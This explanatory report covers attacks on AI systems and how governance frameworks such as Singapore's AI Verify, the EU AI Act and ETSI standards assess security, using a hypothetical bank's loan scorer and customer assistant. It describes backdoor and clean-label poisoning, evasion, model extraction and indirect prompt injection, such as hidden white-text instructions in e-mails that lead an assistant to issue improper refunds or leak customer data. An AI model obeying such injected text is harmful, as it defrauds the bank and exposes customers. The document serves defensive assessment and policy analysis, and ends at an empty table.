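# The security of AI systems against cyber attack, and how governance frameworks assess it

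## What it means to attack and to secure an AI system

An AI system is a trained model together with the data, software, interfaces and infrastructure that run it. People attack AI systems, like any computer, to steal money or information, to make the machine do something its owner did not intend, or to put it out of action. Much of the defence is also the same, since a model runs on servers behind passwords and web pages. But a trained model can also be attacked in ways that ordinary software cannot. An attacker can sometimes change what it does without breaking into anything, by adding records to its training data or sending it a carefully worded e-mail. Governments and standards bodies now want organisations to show that their AI systems can withstand both kinds of attack, although Singapore's AI Verify, an early government framework for testing AI, at first listed security as a principle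 without any check for it.

Computer security traditionally involves protecting three properties. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can access information, integrity that nobody can alter data or behaviour without authority, and availability that legitimate users can use the system when they need it. The British and American cyber security agencies, NCSC and CISA, published *Guidelines for secure AI system development* in November 2023 with agencies from sixteen other countries. The guidelines apply the same ideas to AI systems, which should work as intended, be available when needed, and keep sensitive data from unauthorised parties.

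Security can be confused with robustness and safety. Robustness is a system's capacity to work correctly on inputs its builders did not expect, whoever or whatever produced them. Safety means that the system does not cause harm. A lender's model can fail on any one of the three alone. In a sudden recession, applicants' finances look nothing like the training data and the model scores them wrongly, which is a failure of robustness even though nobody attacked it. If a thief copies the model from a backup disk, security has failed even though the model still scores applicants correctly. A model that nobody has tampered with, and that handles unexpected inputs well, may still fail on safety by giving families loans they cannot repay.

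The properties overlap. An attacker who searches for an input that fools a model is exploiting a lack of robustness, and specialists often reserve "robustness" for resistance to deliberate attack. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) use the term in that narrower sense in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the current edition of the attack taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They add that withstanding attacks is neither the whole of safety nor merely a part of it.

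### A bank with two AI systems

Suppose a bank runs a loan scorer and a customer assistant. The loan scorer is a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories. The bank trained it on records of past loans, each labeled repaid or defaulted. It takes an application (income, debts, employer, payment history, purpose of the loan) and estimates the probability that the applicant will repay. If the probability is above a threshold, the bank pays out the loan without human review. A page on the bank's website lets anyone check in advance whether they would qualify.

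The assistant uses a large language model that the bank rents from an outside company. The company hosts the model, and the bank's software connects to it over the internet. The bank supplies a system prompt (standing instructions placed ahead of every conversation), a store of policy documents for reference, access to customers' accounts, and a tool that issues refunds. The assistant answers customers in a chat window, reads their emails, and pays refunds that it judges due.

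In the terms used by Vassilev and colleagues, the loan scorer is predictive AI and the assistant is generative AI. The assistant is also an agent because it acts through tools. The UK government's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) distinguishes the Developer, who creates or adapts a model or system, from the System Operator, who deploys it. The bank is both for the loan scorer, and it can inspect every file. It also operates the assistant and builds part of it, but it cannot inspect the assistant's central component.

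### The classes of attack

Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by the type of system, the stage of the life cycle at which the attack happens, and the attacker's goal, access and knowledge. The goals follow the traditional security properties, with "privacy" used in place of "confidentiality". For generative AI they add misuse, which means getting a model to produce output that its owner has tried to prevent. A prompt that does this is usually called a jailbreak. For example, a customer who talks the bank's assistant into writing a convincing phishing letter has defeated a restriction without stealing anything from the bank or disabling anything.

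Attacks range from white-box, where the attacker knows the training data, the architecture and the model's settings, to black-box, where the attacker can only send inputs and see the outputs. Few real fraudsters have white-box knowledge, but researchers assume it to learn how a system performs in the worst case. For the same reason, they consider adaptive attackers, who know which defence is in place and design their attacks to defeat it.

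The table lists the classes that matter for the bank. Model weights, which appear in several rows, are the numbers learned in training, and anyone who copies them has the model.

| Attack | What the attacker does | Access needed | Property at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Changes an input so that a trained model gets it wrong | The input; queries to the model help | Integrity |
| Poisoning | Corrupts training data or a model so that it later misbehaves | Some training data or labels, the training code, or the weights | Integrity, availability |
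| Backdoor | Plants a hidden behaviour that a chosen trigger sets off | As for poisoning, plus an input to carry the trigger | Mostly integrity |
| Model extraction | Copies a model, or part of it, by querying it | Queries | Confidentiality |
| Membership inference | Finds out whether a given record was in the training data | Queries; the weights help | Confidentiality |
| Prompt injection | Supplies text that makes a language model follow the attacker's instructions | The chat window (direct), or a document, e-mail or web page the model reads (indirect) | Any |
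| Theft of weights | Copies the model file itself | Storage, a backup or an insider's account | Confidentiality |
| Compromised component | Hides malicious code or a tampered model in something developers install | A library, plug-in or model file that developers trust | Any |
| Ordinary software flaw | Exploits a bug or a careless setting in the surrounding software | Varies | Any |

NIST's taxonomy covers only part of this. Vassilev and colleagues concentrate on attacks that exploit the statistical nature of machine learning and leave attacks on the underlying platform to older cyber security taxonomies. A bank that worked through only their classes of attack could still have an unpatched web server and the refund tool's password in a shared folder.

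### From data collection to retirement

Before it collects any data, the bank needs a threat model, which states who might attack, with what access and resources, and to what end. For the loan scorer, the attacker might be a fraud ring that has a few dozen identities, can read the public eligibility page, can spend a year on the attack, and wants loans it will never repay. Many more people have access to the assistant, because anyone who can send an e-mail can reach it. At the design stage the bank should also apply least privilege, which means giving each user, program or model only the access its task needs. For example, if the assistant can refund at most £50, and only to the card that made the payment, this limits what a successful attacker can gain.

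An attacker can also poison the training data. In label flipping, the crudest form of poisoning, an insider changes "defaulted" to "repaid" on a batch of records. If enough labels are wrong, the model becomes less accurate for everyone, and the bank will probably notice because ordinary accuracy figures fall. A backdoor is much harder to notice. Suppose the fraud ring takes out small loans over a year, always naming the same invented employer, and repays every one. The bank's own records correctly label these loans "repaid". (Attacks that leave the labels alone are called clean-label poisoning.) At the next retraining, the loan scorer learns to associate this employer with good borrowers. The ring then applies for large loans, naming the same employer. Accuracy tests on ordinary applications don't reveal the backdoor, because no ordinary applicant names that employer.

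The bank cannot control the assistant's training data. Developers of large language models collect text from a vast number of websites, often using published lists of addresses. Vassilev and colleagues describe how an attacker can buy a lapsed domain on such a list and replace its content. Publishers can supply a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of the original content, so that developers who download it later can detect the change. A hash doesn't help if the content was malicious from the start. The UK government anticipates that developers will discover poisoned public data only after training, if at all, so it requires them to document where the data came from. It recommends recording at least the source and the date and time of collection, so that developers can later check whether a reported attack affected their data.

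During development the bank installs software libraries and perhaps downloads a ready-made model to adapt. The model file may contain code that runs as soon as somebody loads it, so NCSC and CISA advise developers to treat third-party models as untrusted code, scan them, and open them in isolation. A file with no malicious code may still have a backdoor in the model's weights, which a malware scanner cannot recognise. The backdoor can survive further training on the bank's own data. One kind stays dormant in the original file and appears only after the user compresses the model to run on cheaper hardware, a routine step called quantisation.

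Once the loan scorer is in service, evasion becomes possible. Write *x* for an application, *f*(*x*) for the bank's decision and *δ* for a change to the application. The attacker looks for the smallest change that flips the result:

minimise ‖*δ*‖ subject to *f*(*x* + *δ*) = approve

The bars denote some measure of size. In image recognition, where much of this research began, "small" usually means too slight for a person to see. For a loan application, it means easy to make and plausible. An applicant cannot easily alter a credit history, but can restate the purpose of the loan or keep borrowed money in an account for a month. An attacker who has the model's weights can calculate which changes move the score most. An attacker without them can use the eligibility page. If the page shows a score, the attacker can estimate the effect of each change by trying it. If it shows only yes or no,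 the attacker can still trace the boundary between the two by testing inputs near it. The attacker can also train a substitute model, develop the attack on that, and then use it against the bank's model, because inputs that fool one model often fool another.

An attacker could also use the eligibility page for model extraction, by submitting thousands of invented applications, recording the answers and training a copy of the model on them. The copy only has to make nearly the same decisions as the original, so its parameters can differ. Extraction is often a step towards another attack, since the attacker can study the copy and then return with a white-box attack. Limits on how many queries one user may send slow extraction, and the UK code gives them as an example of a suitable control, but Vassilev and colleagues warn that a determined and well-resourced attacker can get round them.

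Membership inference works because trained models tend to fit the records they were trained on better than new ones. In the simplest method, the attacker computes the model's loss on a record, which measures how far its prediction is from the true outcome, and guesses that the record was in the training data if the loss is below a threshold, usually the average loss on training records. Another method takes more computation: the attacker trains many similar models with and without various records and learns to tell the difference. For the loan scorer, a correct guess reveals that a person once borrowed from this bank, which may not matter much. If the bank had trained a separate model only on customers in arrears, a correct guess would reveal that the person had fallen behind on payments.

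The assistant's characteristic weakness is prompt injection. A customer can try it directly by typing into the chat window that the refund limit no longer applies. Indirect injection, in which the text arrives in material the model processes, is harder to keep out. An e-mail about a lost card might include a line in white type on a white background, stating that the complaints team has approved a refund and giving an account number. Human staff would not see the line, but the model would receive it with the rest of the message. Injected text could also instruct the model to put a customer's details into a web link that the attacker controls (a breach of confidentiality), or to complete an endless task before replying (a loss of availability). Vassilev and colleagues also describe a malicious e-mail that contains instructions for an e-mail assistant to send similar messages to everyone in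 the user's contact list, and so spreads like a computer worm. An attacker could also inject text without e-mail, by planting a page among the bank's policy documents.

The bank must revisit security questions it had already settled as it maintains its systems. Each retraining of the loan scorer gives attackers another chance to poison the training data. The assistant can change without any action by the bank, because its host may replace the underlying model. The UK code therefore requires organisations to re-run evaluations on released models that they intend to use.

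A retired AI system can still be attacked. If old copies of the loan scorer survive on a backup, a thief who steals one gets white-box access to a model trained on real customers' data and a good substitute for its successor, which was trained on much the same data. Deleting a customer's record from the database does not remove its influence on the model's weights. To remove that influence exactly, the bank would have to retrain the model without the record, from scratch or from a saved earlier version. When the bank retires the assistant, it must revoke the assistant's access to accounts and refunds and deal with the logs, which hold years of customers' correspondence.

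### How an AI system differs from ordinary software

A programmer writes ordinary software as explicit instructions that a reviewer can read. Training produced the loan scorer's rules as weights, which contain no line reading "trust applicants from this employer" for a reviewer to find. Vassilev and colleagues note that users of models from outside suppliers may be unable to audit the weights for vulnerabilities as they often can with open-source code. Whoever influences the training data therefore has some of the power that a programmer has over ordinary software.

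Language models also receive instructions and data through a single channel. The bank's system prompt, the customer's question and the text of the e-mail all arrive as one stretch of text. Vassilev and colleagues compare this with SQL injection, an old attack in which a web form passes a visitor's typing to a database and the database executes part of it as a command. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data separately, so that the database never interprets the data as a command. A language model offers no such separation. The bank can put markers around the e-mail and instruct the model to ignore any orders between them. This may help, but the markers and the instruction are only more text in the same input.

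A language model's outputs can also vary between runs, whereas a classifier like the loan scorer normally gives the same application the same score. The model computes a probability for each possible next fragment of text, and the software around it usually picks among them partly at random, so an e-mail that fails once may win a refund when sent again. One refusal is therefore weak evidence that an attack will keep failing, and e-mails cost almost nothing to send, so an attacker can try many times. If an attack works with probability *p* on each attempt, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. An attack that works one time in a hundred has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in a hundred tries.

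Finally, flaws in AI systems can be harder to repair. When an ordinary program shows one customer another's statement, an engineer can usually find the faulty lines, correct them and test the result. If the loan scorer rates a particular odd combination of answers too highly, there may be no specific lines to correct. The bank can retrain it on correctly labelled examples of the attack, which is called adversarial training, but this usually reduces accuracy somewhat on honest applications, and a slightly different combination may still work. The bank cannot retrain the hosted model at will, so it can only adjust the prompt, filter inputs and outputs, or restrict what the assistant can do. The UK government tells operators to recognise that a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems even after they apply controls.

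The system's conventional software, such as the refund tool, is still just as important. If the tool fails to check who is calling it, an engineer can and should fix that in the conventional way.

### Ways of checking

An assessor can check whether the bank's systems are secure by reviewing documents or by testing the systems. In a process check, the assessor confirms that a document shows a step was taken. For example, the bank might have a signed and dated threat model for the assistant. This check can be useful, since a bank that never considered malicious e-mails is unlikely to have defended against them. But the bank can pass it without anyone running the assistant.

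A technical test runs the system and measures what it does. The assessor might send the assistant 500 e-mails with hidden instructions and count the improper refunds. This gives an attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that reach their goal under stated conditions. Those conditions matter as much as the rate, and they include which attacks were used, how many times each was tried, and whether the people who wrote the attacks knew the defences.

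In a penetration test, authorised testers try to break into a system within an agreed scope and time limit. The bank might give them two weeks to test the assistant's web interface and refund tool, and put the payment network out of bounds. The testers report the weaknesses they found and how they exploited them. A red-team exercise starts from an attacker's goal, such as moving £10,000 out of the bank, and lets the team take any route within the rules. They may inject a prompt, or phone the help desk and talk someone into resetting a password. The UK code recommends independent security testers with technical skills relevant to the AI system.

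The term "red teaming" has no settled meaning, and in AI it covers much more than the security exercise. Vassilev and colleagues define it as structured testing, often by adversarial methods, for flaws and vulnerabilities of all kinds, including undesirable behaviour that no attacker provoked. A supplier who reports that a model has "undergone red teaming" may mean that a few people spent an afternoon trying to make it say something offensive, so an assessor has to ask what the team was trying to achieve, which parts of the system it tested, and for how long. Vassilev and colleagues also caution that current evaluations may underestimate what attackers with more time, more resources or better luck could find, and that the findings can change when somebody invents a new attack.

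## How AI Verify left security unassessed, then added a checklist

AI Verify is a voluntary self-assessment that combines process checks and technical tests. It was developed by two Singapore government bodies, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) and the Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC). Security was one of its principles from the beginning. PDPC's short plan from July 2021, *Developing the MVP for AI Governance Testing Framework*, lists it as "Cybersecurity of AI systems". (An MVP, or minimum viable product, is an early version with just enough features for people to try.) For each principle, PDPC planned to write a definition, criteria that a company could test, a test procedure, a metric and, where one existed, a threshold for the metric.

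Josephine Teo, Singapore's Minister for Communications and Information, announced AI Verify at Davos on 25 May 2022. Ten companies had already tried it or commented on it, including Google, DBS Bank and Singapore Airlines, according to the Ministry of Communications and Information's *Singapore launches worlds first AI testing framework and toolkit to promote transparency* (2022). The framework now had eleven principles, but the pilot assessed only eight, leaving out security, data governance and "inclusive growth, societal and environmental well-being". *Singapore's A.I.Verify builds trust through transparency*, an introduction to the pilot on the OECD's AI website, lists process checks for all eight and technical tests for three: explainability, robustness and fairness. A table of assessment methods in the Future of Privacy Forum's *AI Verify*, a think tank's guide to the pilot, marks each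 of the three omitted principles "Presently NA".

A company could therefore complete the pilot without showing anything about its passwords, servers or suppliers. The requirement closest to security was under robustness, where the company had to provide evidence that it had reviewed factors that might affect the model's performance, including adversarial attacks.

### What the toolkit could examine

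A company ran the technical tests with a software toolkit installed on its own computers, so its model and data never had to leave the organisation. The company supplied a trained model and test data, chose its tests, and received a report. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, IMDA assembled the toolkit largely from existing open-source libraries. They include SHAP, which estimates how much each input contributed to a model's output, and AIF360 and Fairlearn, which measure whether a model treats some groups worse than others. For robustness, IMDA added the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a library of methods for attacking and defending models.

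IMDA set up the AI Verify Foundation in June 2023 to develop the toolkit as open-source software. By then more than 50 companies had shown interest in the pilot, according to Microsoft's *Singapore launches AI Verify Foundation* (2023). The foundation's primer, *AI Governance Testing Framework and Toolkit*, explains that the software could then test models that sort inputs into two or more categories and regression models, which predict a number. It could not test generative AI. It also gave no pass or fail, because companies decided what performance to claim and the toolkit only checked the claim. The bank from the earlier example could have tested its loan scorer with the toolkit, but not its assistant.

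Such a tool cannot examine accounts, networks or suppliers, however good its tests are. Its report is a function of two things, the model *m* and the test data *D*:

*R* = *T*(*m*, *D*)

where *T* stands for the chosen tests. Nothing outside *m* and *D* can change *R*. Suppose two banks use the same loan scorer and the same test data. One keeps the model file on a locked-down server, and the other keeps it in a folder that every contractor can open. Their reports will be identical. To tell the two banks apart, an assessor would need different inputs, such as a list of accounts with their permissions, access to the network, or an inventory of the components that each bank has installed.

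The toolkit can partly test for evasion, since an evasion attack needs only a model and an input, but how well it does so depends on the kind of robustness test. In the version that AI Verify now describes for traditional AI, the company measures the model's accuracy on test data, adds noise to the data, and measures again. A small drop means that the model copes well with random errors, but a fraudster chooses changes deliberately. Suppose that one small random change in 10,000 would turn a refused application into an approved one. A bank that added noise once to each of 2,000 refused applications would see no such flip about four times in five, and would conclude that the model was stable. The fraudster can search for a change that works and needs only one. The bank can run the same search using a library built for attacking models, which is a much harder test than adding noise.

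### Reasons for the omission

In January 2023, Yeong, Lee and Tan wrote in *How Singapore is developing trustworthy AI* that testing regimes for security and data governance were "well-developed internationally and hence not included in the current pilot". Yeong was PDPC's deputy commissioner, and Lee and Tan worked on AI at IMDA, so the explanation came from people responsible for the framework. They gave no reason for leaving out inclusive growth.

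The explanation is convincing for the conventional parts of an AI system, because banks already paid penetration testers to attack their websites and a new AI framework had little to add. It is less convincing for attacks on the model. In January 2023, when the officials wrote, a bank checking whether someone had poisoned its loan scorer could find research papers and attack libraries, but would have struggled to find a settled procedure an ordinary assessor could follow. The guidelines from NCSC and CISA appeared ten months later, and the UK government's code of practice came in 2025.

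Even a perfect outside regime would not fully explain the blank in the table. Without duplicating anyone's work, IMDA and PDPC could have added a single process check, for example that the company holds a recent security test report from a recognised tester. Readers of an AI Verify report would then have known whether anyone had looked at security at all.

Two other explanations are plausible, but both are inferences. One is that nobody had agreed on a metric. PDPC wrote in 2021 that thresholds "often do not exist", and Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Singapore launches AI Verify to promote transparency and invites organisations to pilot* (2022) lists collecting industry views on metrics and thresholds among the pilot's aims. But PDPC's remark covered every principle, and the pilot still tested fairness and robustness without thresholds. Security is admittedly harder to measure than fairness. Once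 a bank has chosen a fairness metric, it can calculate it from its own records, whereas an attack success rate depends on who is attacking and how hard they try.

The other explanation is that the toolkit could not reach the infrastructure. This would explain why security had no technical test, but not why it had no process checks. Five of the eight principles in the pilot, including safety and accountability, had only process checks. The pilot could have included process checks for security in 2022 without new software or an agreed metric. Of the three explanations, only the one the officials gave explains why security had neither kind of check.

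### The fourteen checks

IMDA released an updated framework on 29 May 2025, mainly to cover generative AI. All eleven principles now have process checks. *AI Verify Testing Framework* (IMDA and AI Verify Foundation, 2025) lists fourteen outcomes for security, each with one process and a list of suitable evidence. The company ticks "Yes", "No" or "N/A" for each process and can add an explanation. Some of the security checks may predate this edition, because iTnews Asia's *IMDA sets up AI Verify Foundation* reported at the Foundation's launch that process checks already applied to all eleven principles.

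| No. | Outcome | Examples of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 5.1 | Staff know the security risks | Training and attendance records, certifications |
| 5.2 | Security risk assessment | A risk assessment that follows industry standards, with mitigation steps |
| 5.3 | Secure supply chain | Checks on acquired datasets and software libraries; scanning or isolating untrusted models |
| 5.4 | Security trade-offs in choosing a model | Notes on complexity, explainability and the need for sensitive data |
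| 5.5 | AI assets identified and protected | Change records, backups, protection of stored and transmitted data |
| 5.6 | Secure development environment | Access controls on the principle of least privilege, access logs |
| 5.7 | Secure deployment environment | The same, plus firewalls and contingency plans |
| 5.8 | Incident management | Response plans for different attacks and outages |
| 5.9 | Responsible release | Verified signatures and hashes, benchmarks, security testing |
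| 5.10 | Monitoring of inputs | Logs, checks for suspicious inputs, limits on query rates |
| 5.11 | Monitoring of outputs and behaviour | Performance monitoring, human oversight |
| 5.12 | Secure updates | Major updates treated as new versions |
| 5.13 | Vulnerability disclosure | A channel through which users can report problems |
| 5.14 | Disposal of data and models | Records of secure destruction |

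The list covers an AI system's life cycle from staff training to disposal, and a company that took it seriously would hinder many of the attacks described earlier. Access controls make it harder to steal model weights, limits on query rates slow model extraction, and checks on acquired datasets may catch some poisoning. But the terms "prompt injection", "poisoning" and "backdoor" do not appear in the fourteen checks. A company that follows a general software standard can write a thorough risk assessment under 5.2 without considering any of these attacks.

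The wording is also open to interpretation. The framework introduces its examples for the supply chain and for both environments with "can include", so a company may choose among them. It introduces the examples for release with "including", which suggests that the company needs them all.

### Technical tests in the rest of the framework

The *AI Verify Testing Framework* labels five items "technical testing", none of them under security. For explainability, the company calculates how much each feature contributed to the model's output. For safety, it runs benchmarks and red-team sessions to see whether a generative system produces harmful content. For robustness, it compares performance with and without noise, or with reworded and misspelled prompts if the system is generative. Fairness has two items, one for traditional and one for generative AI. All five require values from a technical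 tool, while all fourteen security checks require "internal documentation".

The technical items have no pass marks either, which narrows the difference. For safety, the company's own managers decide whether the scores are acceptable. Still, a reader of a technical result gets a number and some idea of how the company obtained it.

Outcome 5.9 comes closest to a technical test of security. Under it, companies should release a system only after "appropriate and effective security checks and evaluation", and a test performance document can serve as evidence. But the framework doesn't specify any attacks, number of attempts, metric or threshold. It also doesn't specify who should do the testing, or whether the tests should cover the model, the software around it, or both.

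The robustness section might have supplied what 5.9 lacks, since it defines robustness partly as resilience against malicious attackers. It includes process checks for defending a model during training, watching for suspicious queries and blocking suspicious users, and the test with altered prompts may use "adversarial perturbation", meaning changes chosen to cause failure. For the rest, IMDA and the Foundation advise companies to carry out the section alongside "established cybersecurity testing regimes for AI systems". They do not name one. This is much the same reasoning as in 2023, and it leaves a company that has only the framework to go by with two sections on attacks and no method for testing security in either. (Singapore does have separate security guidelines for AI systems, and a Cyber Trust mark for organisations with good cyber security.)

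Other principles also include checks relevant to security. Under safety, companies should document plans for testing, including adversarial testing to find vulnerabilities. Under data governance, they should check whether a generative system reveals personal information. Accountability includes detailed rules on who can access code, data and models. A customer who reads only the security pages of a company's report could miss all of these.

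By 2025 the Foundation already had a tool, Project Moonshot, that could test some aspects of a language model's security. Launched in May 2024, it runs benchmarks and red-team exercises on applications built on large language models. The AI Verify Foundation's *Frequently Asked Questions* compares benchmarks to exam questions. Some of Moonshot's benchmarks test security by checking for data leakage and vulnerability to adversarial prompts. These come from the Starter Kit, a set of voluntary guidelines for testing such applications. IMDA announced the kit in the same month as the new framework, in a release carried by PR Newswire.

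The framework mentions Moonshot as a source of evidence under safety, robustness, fairness and data governance, but not under security. The bank could run Moonshot's adversarial prompts against its assistant and attach the scores to its answer for 5.9, as a careful bank would, but it could also answer "yes" without doing so.

In late 2026, the AI Verify Foundation's web page *AI Verify Testing Framework* still listed the May 2025 edition as the latest, and security still had fourteen checks. The later announcements in the foundation's *News* are about testing services, including a sandbox that pairs companies with specialist testers and a programme that accredits testing firms. Accreditation lasts twelve months and covers a firm's competence in technical testing, but not audits of a company's processes or the risks that arise when a system changes or connects to other systems.

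A standard method may eventually come from ISO/IEC 42119-8, an international standard for benchmarking and red-teaming generative AI that Singapore proposed in April 2026 (Enterprise Singapore, *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts*, 2026). If other countries adopt it, IMDA could cite it under 5.9.

### What a "yes" leaves unknown

Process checks are a reasonable place to start. They are cheap, and a small company without a security team can complete them. They also work for systems like the bank's assistant, whose central model the bank cannot inspect. Some of the outcomes, such as staff training and a channel for reporting vulnerabilities, are procedures, so documents are the natural evidence for them. A fixed set of attacks would also have become a poor test over time. If IMDA had published 500 malicious prompts and a pass mark in May 2025, developers could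 have trained their models to refuse those prompts while attackers moved on to others.

A "no" can also be very informative, because a customer or regulator then knows exactly what the bank lacks, such as an incident plan. They learn much less from a "yes", as two of the checks show when the bank applies them to its assistant.

Suppose that, for item 5.9 on release, two employees spent an afternoon typing 40 prompt injections into the chat window, and the assistant refused every one. They wrote up the results, so the bank has a test performance document and ticks "yes". Even if the 40 attempts were a fair sample of what attackers try, they would not rule out a success rate of about 7% at the usual 95% confidence level (the value of *p* for which (1 − *p*)⁴⁰ = 0.05). At that rate, an attacker who tried ten times would have a slightly better than even chance of getting at least one improper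 refund.

The sample was not fair. The employees never sent an e-mail with hidden instructions, which is the route a stranger would probably use. They didn't adapt their attacks after each refusal, and they didn't check whether the refund tool would accept a request that bypassed the model. The outside company may have replaced the model since. The bank also can't verify the model file's hash, because it has never held the file. Hashes are among the evidence for 5.9, where a single tick covers hashes, benchmarks and security testing.

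Another bank might hire independent testers for two weeks, tell them how the defences work, have them send thousands of e-mails, and fix the weaknesses they find. It would tick the same box. Each bank could describe its testing in the space for elaboration, but the instructions require details only "if necessary".

Check 5.10 covers the monitoring of inputs. The bank logs every chat message, uses a filter to flag suspicious phrases, and limits each customer to 30 messages an hour, so it can answer "yes" and show the log files as evidence. That answer doesn't establish whether the log includes the e-mails that the assistant reads, or whether it preserves any hidden text in them. It also doesn't include how many attacks the filter misses or how many honest customers it flags. The message limit doesn't stop an attacker who sends one e-mail from each of a hundred addresses. The log files also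 don't show that anyone reads them, or that an alert would reach someone in time to stop a refund. The bank could test this by having someone send the assistant a malicious e-mail without warning the staff on duty, and recording whether the filter flagged it, how long the staff took to respond, and whether the money had already gone.

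## What other standards and laws require, and what an assessor can check

A company that wants a method for testing security could look beyond AI Verify to the growing number of laws, standards and codes that mention the security of AI systems. Most of them call for a risk assessment, access controls, some testing and a plan for incidents. They differ in whether compliance is mandatory, who checks it, and how much they specify about the tests.

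### The EU AI Act and its draft standard

The EU's AI Act is the only law among the instruments discussed here. Its Article 15 applies to high-risk systems, which include AI for listed uses, such as recruitment and scoring individuals' creditworthiness, and AI in regulated products such as lifts. These systems must be resilient against outsiders who try to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, their providers need measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control data poisoning, the poisoning of pre-trained components, evasion, attacks on confidentiality, and "model flaws". An amendment in July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties until December 2027 for the listed uses and August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

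A bank in the EU that built its own loan scorer would count as the system's provider and would have to comply. The customer assistant probably falls outside the high-risk category, although anyone with an e-mail account can attack it. The category depends mainly on the harm a system could do to people's health, safety or rights, and much less on how exposed it is to attackers.

For credit scoring, the provider, here the bank, carries out its own conformity assessment, the procedure that shows a product meets a law's requirements. The bank compiles technical documentation, including its security measures and signed, dated test reports, and declares that the system complies. No outside body has to inspect the system before it goes into service, though a supervisory authority can ask for the documentation later. Article 15 doesn't specify which attacks the bank should try or how many may succeed.

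Providers will look for that detail in a standard. Once the EU's Official Journal cites a European standard, a product that conforms to it is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. The candidate for the security part of Article 15 is *prEN 18282*, a draft from CEN and CENELEC, two of Europe's official standards bodies. They sent it to national members for comment in May 2026, more than eight months behind schedule, and its catalogue entry gives January 2027 as the publication date. If it is published then, providers will have almost eleven months to apply the standard before the first high-risk duties begin.

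The draft is much more specific about testing than AI Verify. It has separate sections on testing for resistance to poisoning, adversarial testing, confidentiality testing, red-team exercises, and what testers should assume the attacker knows. It also covers prompt injection, which Article 15 doesn't mention, but its section on threats to generative models is about one page long, compared with about eleven pages on other attacks.

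CEN-CENELEC promise "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure adequately achieves its goal, but these seem unlikely to include numerical pass marks. The section on acceptance criteria shares one page with four other headings, which leaves little room for a threshold for each attack. Providers may also use an alternative to a technique that is not reasonably attainable, if they justify it in the technical documentation. The bank will probably have to set its own criteria and defend them.

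The draft also leaves out conventional security, so an assessor would need a different standard to check the server that runs the loan scorer. The Digital Operational Resilience Act already requires EU banks to test their computer systems, whether or not these contain AI.

### Providers of general-purpose models

The company that hosts the assistant's language model may have duties of its own. The AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk", to carry out adversarial testing and adequately protect the model and its physical infrastructure. Following a voluntary Code of Practice from July 2025 is one way for them to show that they comply.

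Under the security part of the code, a provider first defines a security goal that states which attackers its protections should stop. These must include insiders, as well as outsiders who don't work for a state. The provider then adopts the measures listed in an appendix, or equally effective alternatives. The measures include strict limits on access to unreleased model weights, encryption, and red-team exercises against the provider's own networks. A model is exempt if it is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download.

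This part of the code is mostly about theft. It would reassure the bank that a criminal is unlikely to steal the host's model, but it has little bearing on whether a malicious e-mail can make the assistant issue a refund.

The Commission's powers to enforce the Act's duties on general-purpose models took effect in August 2026, and it issued requests for information the same month. The Commission uses these requests to check a provider's processes, and it can fine a provider that gives incorrect or misleading answers. If the documents are insufficient, it can also evaluate the model. Hardly any of the other instruments provide for such a technical test by a public authority.

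### The ETSI standard and the UK code

*EN 304 223* (2025), from the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), has a wider scope than Article 15. It covers AI systems in general, so it would apply to both of the bank's systems. The standard is based on ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a technical specification published that April, which was itself based on the UK government's code of practice. The specification sets out 13 principles running from design to disposal, which ETSI (2025) breaks down into 72 trackable principles. A notice from techUK, a British trade association, *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, says the UK government will soon update its code to match the new standard.

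ETSI uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. Organisations shall train their staff, keep an inventory of their assets, analyse threats, give an AI system only the permissions it needs on other systems, and test their incident plans. They should maintain humans' ability to oversee the system and be able to restore a known good state after an attack.

A more ambitious requirement is that Developers and System Operators ensure their systems are designed and implemented "to withstand adversarial AI attacks". No operator of a language model could promise this if the requirement is taken literally, and the ETSI standard repeats the UK code's warning about the risk that remains. An assessor therefore has to read it as requiring reasonable effort, but the standard does not define how much effort is reasonable.

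No law requires anyone to follow EN 304 223. EVS, the Estonian standards body, lists no directive or regulation for it in its catalogue entry, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), so complying with it creates no presumption of conformity with the AI Act. A customer could still require it by contract.

Assessors most lack an agreed way of judging compliance. ETSI planned a companion document for this, TS 104 216, which was still in development in January 2026, according to techUK, and there is no sign that it has been published since. ETSI has published two related documents, the 32-page technical report *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Security Testing of AI* (2024) and TS 104 008, which ETSI (2026) announced in January. TS 104 008 sets out a method for automated, continuing conformity assessment, on the grounds that one-off audits can't keep up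 with systems that change through updates and retraining. The method covers quality, safety and transparency as well as security, so it can't replace criteria written for EN 304 223.

### Frameworks, management systems and marks

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023, has one short measure on security, under which organisations evaluate and document a system's security and resilience. NIST has since been working on more detailed material. Its control overlays adapt its general catalogue of security controls to particular uses of AI, such as a single agent or a predictive model. A separate Cyber AI Profile, first drafted in December 2025, adapts its Cybersecurity Framework to AI. The overlays may be more useful to assessors, because the catalogue already has assessment procedures for examining documents, interviewing staff and testing mechanisms.

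ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing AI. An accredited auditor can certify that a company has a working process for identifying and treating AI risks. The certificate covers only that process, so a company could hold one even if one in ten malicious e-mails got its AI assistant to make a payment. ISO/IEC 27090 gives guidance specifically on security threats to AI systems. It was still a draft when CEN-CENELEC used its definitions of data poisoning and model theft.

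Singapore's Cyber Security Agency published voluntary guidelines on securing AI systems in 2024, with a companion guide that includes an annex on technical testing and a list of testing tools. An addendum in June 2026 extended the guidelines to agents such as the bank's assistant. A company filling in AI Verify's security section could use these documents for practical help, but they don't set a pass mark. By contrast, the agency's Cyber Trust mark requires an independent assessor to certify the organisation's cyber security as a whole, which has included its use of AI since 2025.

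| Instrument | Binding? | Main security demand | Evidence | Test method or threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
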